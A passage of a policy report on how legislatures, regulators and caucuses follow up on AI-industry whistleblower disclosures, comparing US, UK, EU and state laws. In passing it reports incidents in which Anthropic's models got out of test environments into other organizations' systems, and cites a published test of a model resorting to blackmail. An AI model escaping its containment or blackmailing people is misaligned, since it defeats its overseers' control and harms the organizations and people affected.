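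Amodei went further in early December. He admitted that the preemption terms had been too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the document as if it were a complete bill, according to 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese news report that includes a translation of his post. He promised to support mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with access like that of employees, and the power to delay or block dangerous models. He wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. Bills that would do much of this are already before Congress or in draft, so lawmakers will be able to compare Anthropic's 2027 lobbying on them with his promises.

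## Who has to follow up after the hearing?

Usually, nobody in Congress has to follow up after a hearing. No general rule requires a committee to find out whether a witness was right or to report what anyone did about the problem. A company that wants to avoid action on a disclosure may therefore not need lobbyists, because it can send a partial answer and wait for members to turn to other issues.

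Some other systems impose a duty to respond to a disclosure or recommendation within a set time. The responses are often late and sometimes lack substance, but legislators can at least see from a missed deadline which questions are still open.

### After the witnesses go home

Members who run out of time at a hearing can send the witness written questions for the record. The chair sets a date for the answers, often a few weeks away, but a witness who misses it faces no automatic penalty. The committee then has to decide whether the answers are worth a subpoena.

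A long reply to legislators' questions can still fail to answer them. Two months after Mark Zuckerberg testified in April 2018, Facebook sent two Senate committees more than 400 pages of written answers. Many of the answers repeated earlier statements or left out the specific facts senators had requested.

Letters put even less pressure on a company. Knowingly lying to a committee's investigation can be a crime, but leaving something out of a voluntary reply usually isn't. Casar learned only from a newspaper what OpenAI's August 2026 reply had left out.

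Follow-up also depends on people who may leave. A staff member who has spent months with a source knows which records matter and which answers were evasive, while a successor may have only a folder of notes. Senator Durbin, who chaired the January 2024 hearing with Zuckerberg, retires in January 2027. Hawley will lose his subcommittee chairmanship when Democrats take over that month, and his successor can continue the OpenAI investigation or drop it. In the House, subpoenas lapse at the end of each Congress, so a new chair would have to reissue them.

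The evidence can become inaccessible. A House member's office papers belong to the member, not to the House, so an insider's documents can leave Congress when the member does. Committee records go to the National Archives, where most House records stay closed for 30 years. Two offices can also each have part of the evidence on the same issue without knowing it. Pooling their files is risky because wider sharing makes it easier for an employer to identify the source.

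The closest thing to a general duty to follow up is that committees in both chambers must report on their activities every two years. A committee can meet this requirement by listing its hearings, without saying whether OpenAI fixed the access controls that Saunders described.

Some members choose to keep following up. Blumenthal and Blackburn have pursued Haugen's disclosure through three Congresses, but nobody would have been required to take over if they had stopped.

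### What existing offices cannot do

The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds is the only office in Congress that works full time on how members handle whistleblowers. Devine, Jones and colleagues report in *2025 Annual Report* that it has four employees and $1.25 million a year. It gave 258 confidential consultations on individual cases to 136 House offices in 2025, and advised 225 offices on how to receive and track disclosures. It also maintains a tool that lists which committees may have jurisdiction over a complaint.

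The Ombuds cannot investigate a disclosure, and House offices don't have to use its services. The steps in its *Whistleblower DO Starter Pack*, such as giving a whistleblower a timeline for follow-up, are optional too. Devine and colleagues measure their work mainly by training, consultations and staff satisfaction. Those figures don't measure how many disclosures led to an inquiry or a correction. In a survey of people who had used the office, 84 percent felt more confident working with whistleblowers, while 8 percent said their office had strengthened its intake process. Only 107 people replied, 15 percent of those asked.

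The office's work is also easily interrupted. It closed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025 when government funding lapsed. But it spent only about 73 percent of its appropriation that year, so a larger budget alone would not make it follow up after hearings. The House would have to change its mandate, which covers advice and training.

The Senate has no equivalent office. It has a Whistleblower Protection Caucus, which Grassley and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, founded in 2015. The caucus promotes protective laws and encourages colleagues to take whistleblowers seriously. It is an informal group, so it cannot issue a subpoena, hold a markup or require another senator to answer a disclosure. Grassley's influence over whistleblower policy comes mostly from his seniority and his chairmanship of the Judiciary Committee.

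The Securities and Exchange Commission can investigate and punish companies, and it pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties in cases that bring in more than $1 million. But it enforces only securities law. It could act if a company misled investors about safety or stopped employees from contacting the agency, but it couldn't act on a model's dangers alone if there was no securities violation. The SEC also keeps investigations confidential and generally won't tell a whistleblower whether it has opened one. Senators who know an insider has gone to the SEC may assume someone is handling the matter, with no way to check.

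The Federal Trade Commission has broader powers over unfair and deceptive business practices. It can order companies to answer questions even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law, which a member of the minority party in Congress cannot do. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, about chatbots that act as companions. Studies based on these orders can take years. In December 2020 the FTC ordered nine social media and video companies to explain how they used personal data, and its staff published their findings in September 2024. No rule requires the FTC to investigate an individual insider's complaint or tell Congress what came of it.

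CAISI tests AI systems, so it has more relevant expertise than either agency and could help a committee judge whether a test result was alarming. But Congress has not given it the power to demand a company's logs or question its employees. If a committee sent CAISI an insider's claim, CAISI would not have to investigate, and if it did, it would need the company's voluntary cooperation.

### How federal employees get an answer

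Federal employees have a more formal route through the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), an independent agency that receives their disclosures and protects them from retaliation. Section 1213 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code gives the OSC 45 days to decide whether a disclosure is substantially likely to reveal a legal violation, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

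If a disclosure passes that test, OSC sends it to the head of the agency concerned, who must investigate and report within 60 days, or later if OSC agrees in writing. The agency head must review and sign the report, which has to describe the investigation, the evidence, any violations, and what the agency has done or plans to do. The whistleblower then has 15 days to comment. OSC judges whether the findings seem reasonable and can ask for more if they don't.

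OSC sends the report, the comments and its own assessment to the president and the congressional committees that oversee the agency. If the agency misses its deadline, the law requires OSC to send those committees the original allegations with a note about the failure.

The process covers current and former federal employees and applicants, so a CAISI scientist who thought officials had buried a dangerous test result could use it. It does not cover people at private companies, such as an OpenAI engineer who had run the same test.

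AI insiders have no office with the powers of the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (OSC). If one had existed when Saunders testified on September 17, 2024, OSC's deadlines would have required it to assess his claim about stolen models by November 1. If it had referred the claim that day, OpenAI's signed report would have been due on December 31, three days before that Congress ended. Instead, nobody was obliged to establish whether Saunders was right.

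Real cases take much longer. For *Office of Special Counsel*, a 2018 audit, GAO, Congress's auditing agency, reviewed 71 referrals that OSC had closed in fiscal 2016. None had produced a reply within 60 days. These were the typical delays:

| Step | Legal limit | Median in the 2018 audit |
|---|---|---|
| OSC assesses and refers the disclosure | 15 days then, 45 since December 2017 | 91 days |
| Agency sends its first reply | 60 days, unless OSC extends it | 169 days |
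| Agency sends its final supplemental reply | Set by OSC | 289 days after referral |

At those speeds, the first reply to Saunders would have arrived around June 2025, after the Congress that heard the testimony had ended but early in the next one.

OSC had tolerated many of these delays, granting an average of 88 percent of agencies' requests for more time between 2011 and 2016. Whistleblower advocates told GAO that OSC could put more pressure on agencies by reporting them to Congress. OSC officials answered that closing a case early would hurt the whistleblower, who would have to file again to get a full investigation. Their worry is reasonable, but an agency that expects an extension has little reason to hurry. OSC could address both concerns by telling Congress that a reply is late while keeping the case open.

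In January 2025, Hampton Dellinger, then the special counsel, complained that "too often agencies are taking far longer" than 60 days to answer referrals from the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) (*Special Counsel Provides Update on Implementation of OSC's Transparency and Accountability Proposal*, 2025). OSC had already begun listing overdue referrals. It would now also publish short summaries of allegations that had gone unanswered for more than 90 days, if the whistleblower agreed and publication would not harm the investigation. He also insisted that agency heads sign the reports themselves, because some had been leaving it to subordinates.

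President Trump fired Dellinger the next month. PEER, a group that supports public employees, argued that removing the leaders of OSC and other watchdogs had made those offices less effective. But OSC called the year "one of the most productive and impactful in OSC history" in *OSC Delivers Exceptional Performance in Fiscal Year 2025*. It opened 2,535 disclosure cases, about 800 more than the year before, and sent 49 reports to the president and Congress, up from 43, according to FEDmanager's *Hatch Act Cases Against Former Feds Resume*.

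The Law Office of Justin Schnitzer reached the opposite conclusion from OSC's data in *Federal Whistleblower Oversight Has Functionally Collapsed* (2026), which counts only 27 referrals for investigation in 2025, about 1 percent of the disclosures OSC received. Both sets of figures can be right, because a report that reaches Congress one year may come from a referral made a year or two earlier. If so, the number of reports will soon fall. The low rate doesn't prove that OSC ignored good cases, since many disclosures lack evidence or belong elsewhere. Even in fiscal 2016, under different leadership, only about 5 percent of the disclosure cases OSC closed had been referred.

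Some filter is necessary, because if Congress required a full answer to every message from an insider, staff would spend their time on paperwork and companies would send form letters. But whoever controls the filter can weaken the duty to answer by referring fewer cases, without changing the law.

### Duties to respond in Britain, California and the EU

In Britain, follow-up begins when a select committee, a group of legislators that examines a subject or government department, publishes a report. By convention, the government replies to the report's recommendations within two months, and the committee or the department publishes the reply. The public can then compare the reply with the report point by point.

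The government does not always meet the deadline. The House of Commons science and technology committee published its final report on AI governance in May 2024, shortly before a general election, and received the government's reply in January 2025. The election explains much of the delay, but a new government from a different party still answered the previous Parliament's report. In Congress, by contrast, a change of party control can end an inquiry.

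Replies can also be unhelpful. The Commons culture committee heard from Christopher Wylie, who had exposed the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, and then issued an interim report on disinformation in July 2018. The government replied in October. Damian Collins, the committee's chair, called the reply "disappointing and a missed opportunity" and complained that ministers were using other investigations to put off decisions.

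*Selective Influence* (2011), by Meg Russell and Meghan Benton, provides the best evidence on the system. It tracked the recommendations of seven select committees between 1997 and 2010 and found that the government accepted about 40 percent of them. That is a respectable rate, though some recommendations asked for little, and ministers may already have planned some of the changes they accepted. The convention also applies only to the government, so if a committee recommended that ministers investigate OpenAI, the ministers would be expected to respond but OpenAI would not have to.

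California requires the company to follow up. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting violations of the act and specific, substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk. The company must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response, and brief its officers and directors at least quarterly. If the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring had used such a channel, the company's directors should have learned of a qualifying warning within three months.

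The channel protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed weak access controls might not qualify. The company also investigates itself, and the monthly updates go to the employee, not to legislators.

California employees can take the same concerns to the state attorney general, but SB 53 sets no deadline for a decision on them. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Starting in January 2027, both offices must publish annual summaries without identifying details. Until then, nobody outside the state government can say much about how well the system works. Even after that, a legislator may learn that employees filed a dozen reports but not which company they concerned,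 unless one of the offices chooses to share more.

In the European Union, people can report suspected violations of the EU's AI Act directly to a regulator. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online tool for this in November 2025. People who use it can stay anonymous and still exchange messages with the office. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the act.

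That directive gives national authorities seven days to acknowledge most reports and three months, or six in justified cases, to tell the whistleblower what they have done or plan to do. The deadlines don't apply to the AI Office, which would probably receive any report about a leading model.

The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a formal alert with its reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model or order the company to reduce the risk, but the act neither requires it to use these powers nor sets a deadline for a decision. However, the AI Office already has the expertise and legal powers to check an insider's claim, while a congressional committee would need help with both. The Commission could not enforce these rules against general-purpose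 models until August 2026, so there is little record to judge.

| System | What triggers it | Who must respond, and when | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, after a hearing | Nothing automatic | Nobody, unless a committee compels an answer | Whatever the committee or company releases |
| US Office of Special Counsel | A federal employee's disclosure that OSC finds substantially likely to be right | Agency head, in 60 days unless OSC allows more | OSC sends the report to Congress and posts case information online |
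| UK select committees | A committee's report | The government, in two months by convention | The full report and reply |
| California, company channel | A qualifying employee's report of danger or a violation | The company, with monthly updates to the employee | Nothing about individual reports |
| EU, national authorities | A report under the whistleblower directive | The authority, usually in three months | Usually nothing about individual reports |
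| EU, scientific panel | The panel's formal alert | The Commission may act, with no deadline in the act | Publication not required |

In the American federal system and in California, the organization accused of wrongdoing also investigates the accusation. OSC partly offsets this by letting the whistleblower comment and by sending everything to Congress. California has no similar outside check on a company's internal inquiry, though the employee can go to the attorney general.

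### The new House caucus

Three House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on November 19, 2026, and want it to respond quickly to AI incidents. Its co-chairs are George Whitesides, a California Democrat; Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had asked about AI doing its own research; and Don Beyer. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), from Whitesides' office, cites the Hugging Face break-in and three incidents in which Anthropic's models got out of their test environments and into other organizations' systems.

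After a serious incident, the caucus plans to bring in developers, independent experts and officials to brief members and staff, then identify possible policy responses. It also wants to endorse bills, connect offices with experts, and involve members who don't sit on the committees that handle AI. The briefings could reduce one problem that follows a hearing, because 29 offices would receive the same account at the same time instead of relying on scattered letters.

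Eight of the 29 members are Republicans, counting Moran. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) describes the Republican share as notable because the White House opposes AI regulation. The members include Casar, Lieu, and the main sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act. They already disagree about preemption, so the caucus may find it easier to agree on what happened in an incident than on what to do about it.

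Like the Senate's whistleblower caucus, the new group cannot issue subpoenas or hold markups. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups* (2021), a House caucus has no legal identity and cannot hire staff, receive separate office space or take money from outside groups. Members can assign their own employees to its work. Under the rules in 2021, a caucus could pool office money for staff only if it had registered in the previous Congress and had shared employees from at least 15 members' offices.

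If OpenAI declined to attend a briefing, the caucus would have to persuade a committee chair to step in. Some of its members could help. Jay Obernolte, for example, chairs the House Science Committee's research and technology subcommittee. Twelve days after the launch, he held a subcommittee hearing on how AI is improving Americans' lives. Witnesses included the mathematician Terence Tao and people from biotechnology, space research and a veterans' organization (House Science Committee, *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing*, 2026). AI's benefits are a proper subject for a hearing, and the subcommittee did not have to return to the summer's break-ins first.

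The caucus could do some useful follow-up without new powers, such as keeping a public list of the questions lawmakers have asked after each incident, the dates they set, and the answers they are still waiting for. Confidential disclosures would be harder to handle, since passing them to 29 offices would put sources at risk. The members would also have to keep the list going through the change of Congress on January 3, 2027, when the caucus will need to register again.

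## Where has similar evidence led to law, and what was different?

Haugen's evidence helped shape Britain's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and Congress has sometimes acted within months of learning about a problem. In several of these cases legislators already had a bill when the insider spoke, and in others no insider played a visible part. Insiders have more often changed what a law contained than caused legislators to write one.

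### Haugen in London and Brussels

The British government published a draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021, five months before Haugen testified to the US Senate. In July, Parliament created the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, with members from both Houses, to examine the draft and report by December 10, according to the committee's minutes. When Haugen testified to the committee on October 25, its members were already reviewing a draft bill and had less than seven weeks left to propose changes.

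Their questions were often about that text. Jim Knight, a Labour peer, asked whether the draft was wrong to cover harm to individuals but not to society. Beeban Kidron, an independent peer, asked whether the law could make safer design mandatory. Haugen answered with specific requests, according to the transcript, *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill* (Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, 2021). She said that companies should have to assess the risks of their products and that the law should specify how good the assessments must be, because Facebook "will give you a bad one if it can".

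She also wanted companies to report results for separate groups of users. Facebook could already divide the US population into about 600 such groups, and 4 percent of the groups received 80 percent of the COVID-19 misinformation. If the groups were equal in size, a user in one of the worst-affected groups saw about 96 times as much misinformation as a user elsewhere (80/4 divided by 20/96), a difference that an average for all users would hide.

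The Act became law on October 26, 2023. It contains some of what she asked for:

| Haugen's request | Draft bill, May 2021 | Online Safety Act, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for the quality of risk assessments | Required assessments | Requires "suitable and sufficient" assessments |
| Results for separate groups of users | Separate attention to children's age groups | No general requirement |
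| Paid advertising covered | Excluded | The largest services must act against fraudulent ads |
| Harm to society covered | Harm to individuals only | Harm to individuals only |
| Safety by design | Not a stated aim | A stated aim of the Act |
| Companies' research published after a year | No | No |

The wording on risk assessments is the most plausible link to Haugen's evidence, since the committee recommended minimum standards for them after she had explained why they were needed. But the committee's evidence came from more than 50 witnesses and 230 written submissions, according to *Carnegie UK responds to the report of the Joint Committee* (Perrin, Woods and Walsh, 2021). One witness, a consumer journalist named Martin Lewis whose face scammers had used in ads, had more to do with the rules on fraudulent ads than Haugen did. She had been worried about angry political ads, which are cheaper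 to run because they attract more clicks.

The committee's members also stayed involved. Its chair, Damian Collins, was briefly the minister responsible for the bill in 2022, and Kidron kept pressing in the House of Lords for stronger protection of children. Even so, the Act took two years from Haugen's testimony. Britain changed prime ministers twice during that time, and Conservatives objected that rules on material that was legal but harmful to adults would restrict free speech. The government dropped those rules and kept the ones for children. It could pass this compromise because it had a majority in the House of Commons and controlled most of the timetable there, while the sponsors of the Kids Online Safety Act had neither advantage in the US House.

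The European Parliament heard Haugen on November 8, 2021. According to the Parliament's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen testifies in Parliament on 8 November* (2021), its Internal Market Committee was already working on the Digital Services Act, which the European Commission had proposed in December 2020. The proposal required the largest platforms to assess their risks to society, pay for outside audits and give approved researchers access to data. After the hearing, the committee's chair, Anna Cavazzini, said users should be able to choose a chronological feed, but the proposal already contained an option that did not rely on profiling them.

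Haugen praised the proposal as a possible "global gold standard" and advised members to consult other former employees of technology companies (Rogal, 2021, *EU's Digital Services Act has potential to be a global gold standard*). She also warned them not to exempt news media from platforms' moderation, because disinformation campaigns would pose as news outlets. Publishers wanted the exemption, and researchers who study disinformation had opposed it before she testified. The committee left it out in December 2021, and the full Parliament rejected it in January 2022. Haugen became a well-known ally of the exemption's opponents weeks before the vote. A weaker protection for media became law separately in 2024.

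The final act also gave nonprofit researchers, not only academics, access to data that platforms already make public. Haugen had told the British committee that thousands of outside researchers should be looking at such data, but many research groups had also asked for this access. The rule has had some effect. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access.

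The Digital Services Act became law on October 19, 2022, eleven months after Haugen's appearance. Neither European law can be credited to her, because both were already in progress before she shared Facebook's documents with anyone in Europe. But she could tell European legislators which clause of a pending bill would fail and why, which she could not do in Washington.

### How AI insiders changed California's bill

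California also had a bill under way when AI insiders went public. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the state Senate approved it 32 to 1 in May. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to test whether the models could help cause mass casualties or major cyberattacks.

The influence of insiders is clearer in this bill than in any other AI bill. In June, shortly after the Right to Warn letter, an Assembly committee recommended broader whistleblower protection. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, helped add it because insiders had said they felt muzzled by their agreements. The expanded text let employees report a model capable of causing critical harm even if the company had broken no law, which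 was the gap the letter had identified.

Kokotajlo told the same reporters that he had witnessed a breach of safety procedures in 2022, when Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without approval. He said the bill might have prevented the breach or led someone to report it promptly. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 21 to oppose the bill. The next day, in the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), Kokotajlo and Saunders urged California's leaders to support it. About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta then signed a statement of support, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

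Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) objected that the bill chose which models to regulate by their cost and computing power, although a smaller, specialized model could be just as dangerous. The insiders had given the governor reasons to distrust the companies, but little evidence about which models to regulate. Meta, Google and more than 130 startup founders had also opposed the bill. The large companies had said little about its whistleblower provisions in their long letters to lawmakers.

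After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a group of experts to recommend a better approach. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. The group's June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), compared AI companies' internal research with that of tobacco companies, which had known about the dangers of smoking and hidden them. It recommended transparency and incident reports. Its principles also included whistleblower protection (MLex, *California working group releases report on frontier AI policy*, 2025).

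Wiener had meanwhile started again with the least controversial part of his old bill. In the spring of 2025, his new bill, SB 53, contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing center. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recorded no opposition in April, and the state Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in May. Wiener added the transparency rules, which drew on the experts' report, only after that vote, so the senators had voted mostly for whistleblower protections.

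The larger bill, SB 53, met more resistance, and Wiener gave up a good deal to pass it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes that answered opponents' concerns. These changes removed independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, with penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30 percent for repeat offenses. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for a repeat offense. SB 53's $1 million maximum is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company subject to the bill's full requirements.

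Newsom signed SB 53 a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The law came almost sixteen months after the Right to Warn letter and protects some of the people who wrote it, or would if they still worked in the industry. Anthropic supported the bill while several trade groups opposed it or asked for changes.

Haugen's disclosure may have helped indirectly. In Encode's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025), groups that had worked on the harms of social media told Newsom that policymakers had failed to act when those platforms were new, and that California should not repeat the mistake with AI.

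### New York and Illinois acted without a major disclosure

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months after Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, once legislators had agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and used to work as a data scientist. No insider's disclosure appears to have prompted the bill.

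The act has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. New York had less need of them because its labor law already protects employees of private companies who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as an exception among the states for this reason.

Illinois moved faster still. Its SB 315 began in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. Illinois legislators often keep such placeholder bills so they can insert new text late in a session. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, inserted the AI text on May 11, 2026. The Senate passed the bill ten days later by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it unanimously on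 May 29. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, eight weeks after the AI text appeared.

The eight weeks followed months of preparation. Edly-Allen had filed an earlier version in February. Moore (2026) reported in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* that senators held two very long hearings in April on nearly four dozen AI bills, while negotiators met privately with the companies. Illinois also had a crowded agenda, but its senators considered the AI bills together instead of waiting for a free week for each one.

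OpenAI and Anthropic had begun the spring on opposite sides. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed a different bill, which would have shielded developers from liability for some disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. By May both companies supported SB 315. Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans and the nonprofit Secure AI were among those who recommended amendments to it. One amendment clarified that the act creates no new civil liability, and another postponed a deadline to 2028 (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*).

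SB 315 requires yearly outside audits, which the companies might not have wanted and which Wiener had dropped from SB 53. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The audits will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, and Scott Wisor of Secure AI admitted that a company could follow its plan and still release something dangerous (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

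Wisor had earlier told Illinois senators that three leading companies had found in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. California's Assembly committee cited Anthropic's published blackmail test in its analysis of SB 53. In both states, some of the most alarming evidence came from reports that companies had chosen to publish. Insiders are most needed to disclose what those reports leave out, such as OpenAI's poor monitoring of its tests.

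Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office in all three states, although many Republicans also voted for the bills. The bills did not need a 60-vote majority, and nobody demanded that they override another government's laws. Industry also supported them partly because of the stalemate in Washington, since a company that cannot get one federal standard has a reason to help a third state copy the first two. An OpenAI representative told Illinois senators that matching laws in three large states could "help create a de facto national direction of travel".

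The laws' sponsors do not think they have solved the problem. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (September 2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues asked AI companies to agree among themselves on a slower, independently verified pace of development. The sponsors expected the technology to advance faster than governments could act.

New York City is trying a more direct way to bring insiders' evidence to the legislators who vote. Three former AI researchers testified before the City Council in October 2026. Two of them, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified under subpoena, which is rare for the Council but can help a witness who is worried about a confidentiality agreement. The Council's speaker, Julie Menin, had proposed the AI bills under discussion, and all 51 members were invited to the hearing, the first of its kind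 since 2022, according to Gioino. The members who will vote could therefore question the insiders themselves. After two months, it is too early to judge the result.

### Three federal laws on other subjects

Congress can act quickly after a scandal. Sherron Watkins, a vice president at the energy company Enron, warned its chairman in August 2001 that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Enron went bankrupt that December. Watkins testified to a House subcommittee on February 14, 2002, and President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30, five and a half months later.

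Michael Oxley, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, introduced the main bill the same day she testified, so her testimony did not produce it. Her case more clearly influenced the act's whistleblower section. After she raised her concerns, a lawyer advised Enron that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley used that advice to argue for federal protection, and Congress gave it to employees of publicly traded companies.

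Accounting firms lobbied against the stricter proposals, having successfully opposed some earlier ones. The Senate version of the bill was awaiting a floor vote when the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted on June 25 that it had misstated its accounts by $3.8 billion. The Senate passed the bill 97 to 0 less than three weeks later. Members could see the bankruptcies, lost jobs and ruined pensions, and showing that the accounts had been false did not require an experiment.

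In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), Yale law professor Roberta Romano reviewed the research behind the act's main corporate governance rules. She found little evidence that several of them would work, and argued that Congress had rushed to adopt old proposals in a panic. Defenders of the act reply that those studies could not measure its effect on investors' trust. Either way, legislators tend to respond to a disaster by enacting whatever proposals are ready, good or bad.

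Edward Snowden's disclosures took longer to lead to law. Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The first report, published on June 5, 2013, reproduced a secret court order to the phone company Verizon, and officials soon acknowledged the order. Members of Congress could therefore debate the program without first having to establish that it existed.

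They still failed to pass a law for almost two years. The House narrowly rejected an attempt to stop the program in July 2013. It passed a reform bill, the USA FREEDOM Act, in 2014, but that bill fell two votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate. A deadline then changed the bargaining, because the section of the Patriot Act on which the government based the program would expire on June 1, 2015. That May, a federal appeals court ruled that the section had never authorized the program. The power lapsed, and on June 2, a day after the deadline, the Senate passed the reform 67 to 32 and President Obama signed it.

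The expiry worked because senators who opposed reform would lose the surveillance power if Congress did nothing. The end of a Congress instead helps opponents of an AI bill, because the bill dies if it hasn't passed. The yearly defense bill is the closest thing AI legislation has to the deadline in the Snowden case, but negotiators can remove an AI amendment and pass the rest.

Large technology companies supported the USA FREEDOM Act because their customers abroad were worried about American surveillance. The act ended the NSA's own bulk collection of phone records, which relied on a legal authority that was about to expire. It left alone the agency's larger programs for collecting foreigners' communications, some of which Snowden had also exposed.

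The case for the TAKE IT DOWN Act relied on victims who publicly described what had happened to them, rather than on an insider. One was Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas. In October 2023 a classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of her and shared them on Snapchat, where they stayed up for months until her senator, Ted Cruz, intervened. He and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024. It would make it a crime to publish such images and require platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request.

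The Senate passed the bill without objection that December, but the House did not act before the Congress ended. In 2025 Cruz became chair of the Commerce Committee, which handled the bill, and the first lady, Melania Trump, campaigned for it. The House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and it became law on May 19, eleven months after its introduction.

Civil liberties groups warned that platforms would delete lawful images to avoid penalties, and they had raised a similar objection to the Kids Online Safety Act. The objection was weaker here because the law covers one kind of image, and the person shown in it usually knows whether they agreed to its publication. Platforms do not have to predict which posts will harm which teenager. Berry's account was also simple to check, unlike a claim that a model might one day escape its developer's control.

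### Testing the four explanations

The table compares these laws with two stalled federal bills. The count of months starts at the main disclosure or testimony in each jurisdiction. An asterisk marks a law that had no important insider disclosure, so its count starts when legislators introduced the first version of the bill.

| Law or bill | Months to enactment | Bill existed at the time of the disclosure? | Deadline | Visible disaster | Committee in charge | Industry position |
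|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | 24 | Yes | Committee's report date, then the end of the session | A teenager's death linked to social media | Joint committee created for the draft | Opposed in part |
| EU Digital Services Act | 11 | Yes | None fixed | None | Internal Market Committee | Opposed in part |
| California SB 53 | 16 | Yes, as SB 1047 | End of the session | None | Privacy and judiciary committees, after an expert report | Divided |
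| New York RAISE Act | 9* | – | End of the session | None | Ordinary committees | Divided |
| Illinois SB 315 | 5* | – | End of the spring session | None | Senate Executive Committee, with an AI subcommittee | OpenAI and Anthropic in favor; trade groups critical |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 5.5 | Introduced the same day | None fixed | Enron and WorldCom | Financial committees | Accounting firms opposed |
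| USA FREEDOM Act | 24 | No | Expiry of a surveillance power | None | Judiciary committees | Technology companies in favor |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | 11* | – | End of Congress, missed once | Identifiable victims | Senate Commerce, chaired by the sponsor in 2025 | Meta and Google in favor |
| Kids Online Safety Act | 62 so far | No | End of Congress, missed twice | Teenagers' deaths | Senate Commerce; House Energy and Commerce | Divided |
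| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | 30 so far | No | End of Congress | None | Senate HELP | No known public campaign against it |

The crowded-agenda explanation fits these cases best, provided it covers who controls the agenda as well as how full it is. Britain's government scheduled its own bill, and Cruz chaired the committee that handled his. In each of the three states, the governor and legislative leaders belonged to the same party and could agree on a text among themselves. Snowden's case was different because nobody in charge of the Senate's schedule wanted the reform until a useful power was about to expire. House leaders have had no similar reason to take up the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act.

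Weak technical capacity explains less of the difference. Britain's committee relied on Haugen and other outsiders to understand Facebook's algorithms, and Congress needed hardly any technical knowledge to ban fake nude pictures. Expertise did matter in California, where an outside group gave Governor Newsom, who had vetoed one bill, a basis for signing another, SB 53. But this worked only because Newsom had already said in his veto message that "safety protocols must be adopted".

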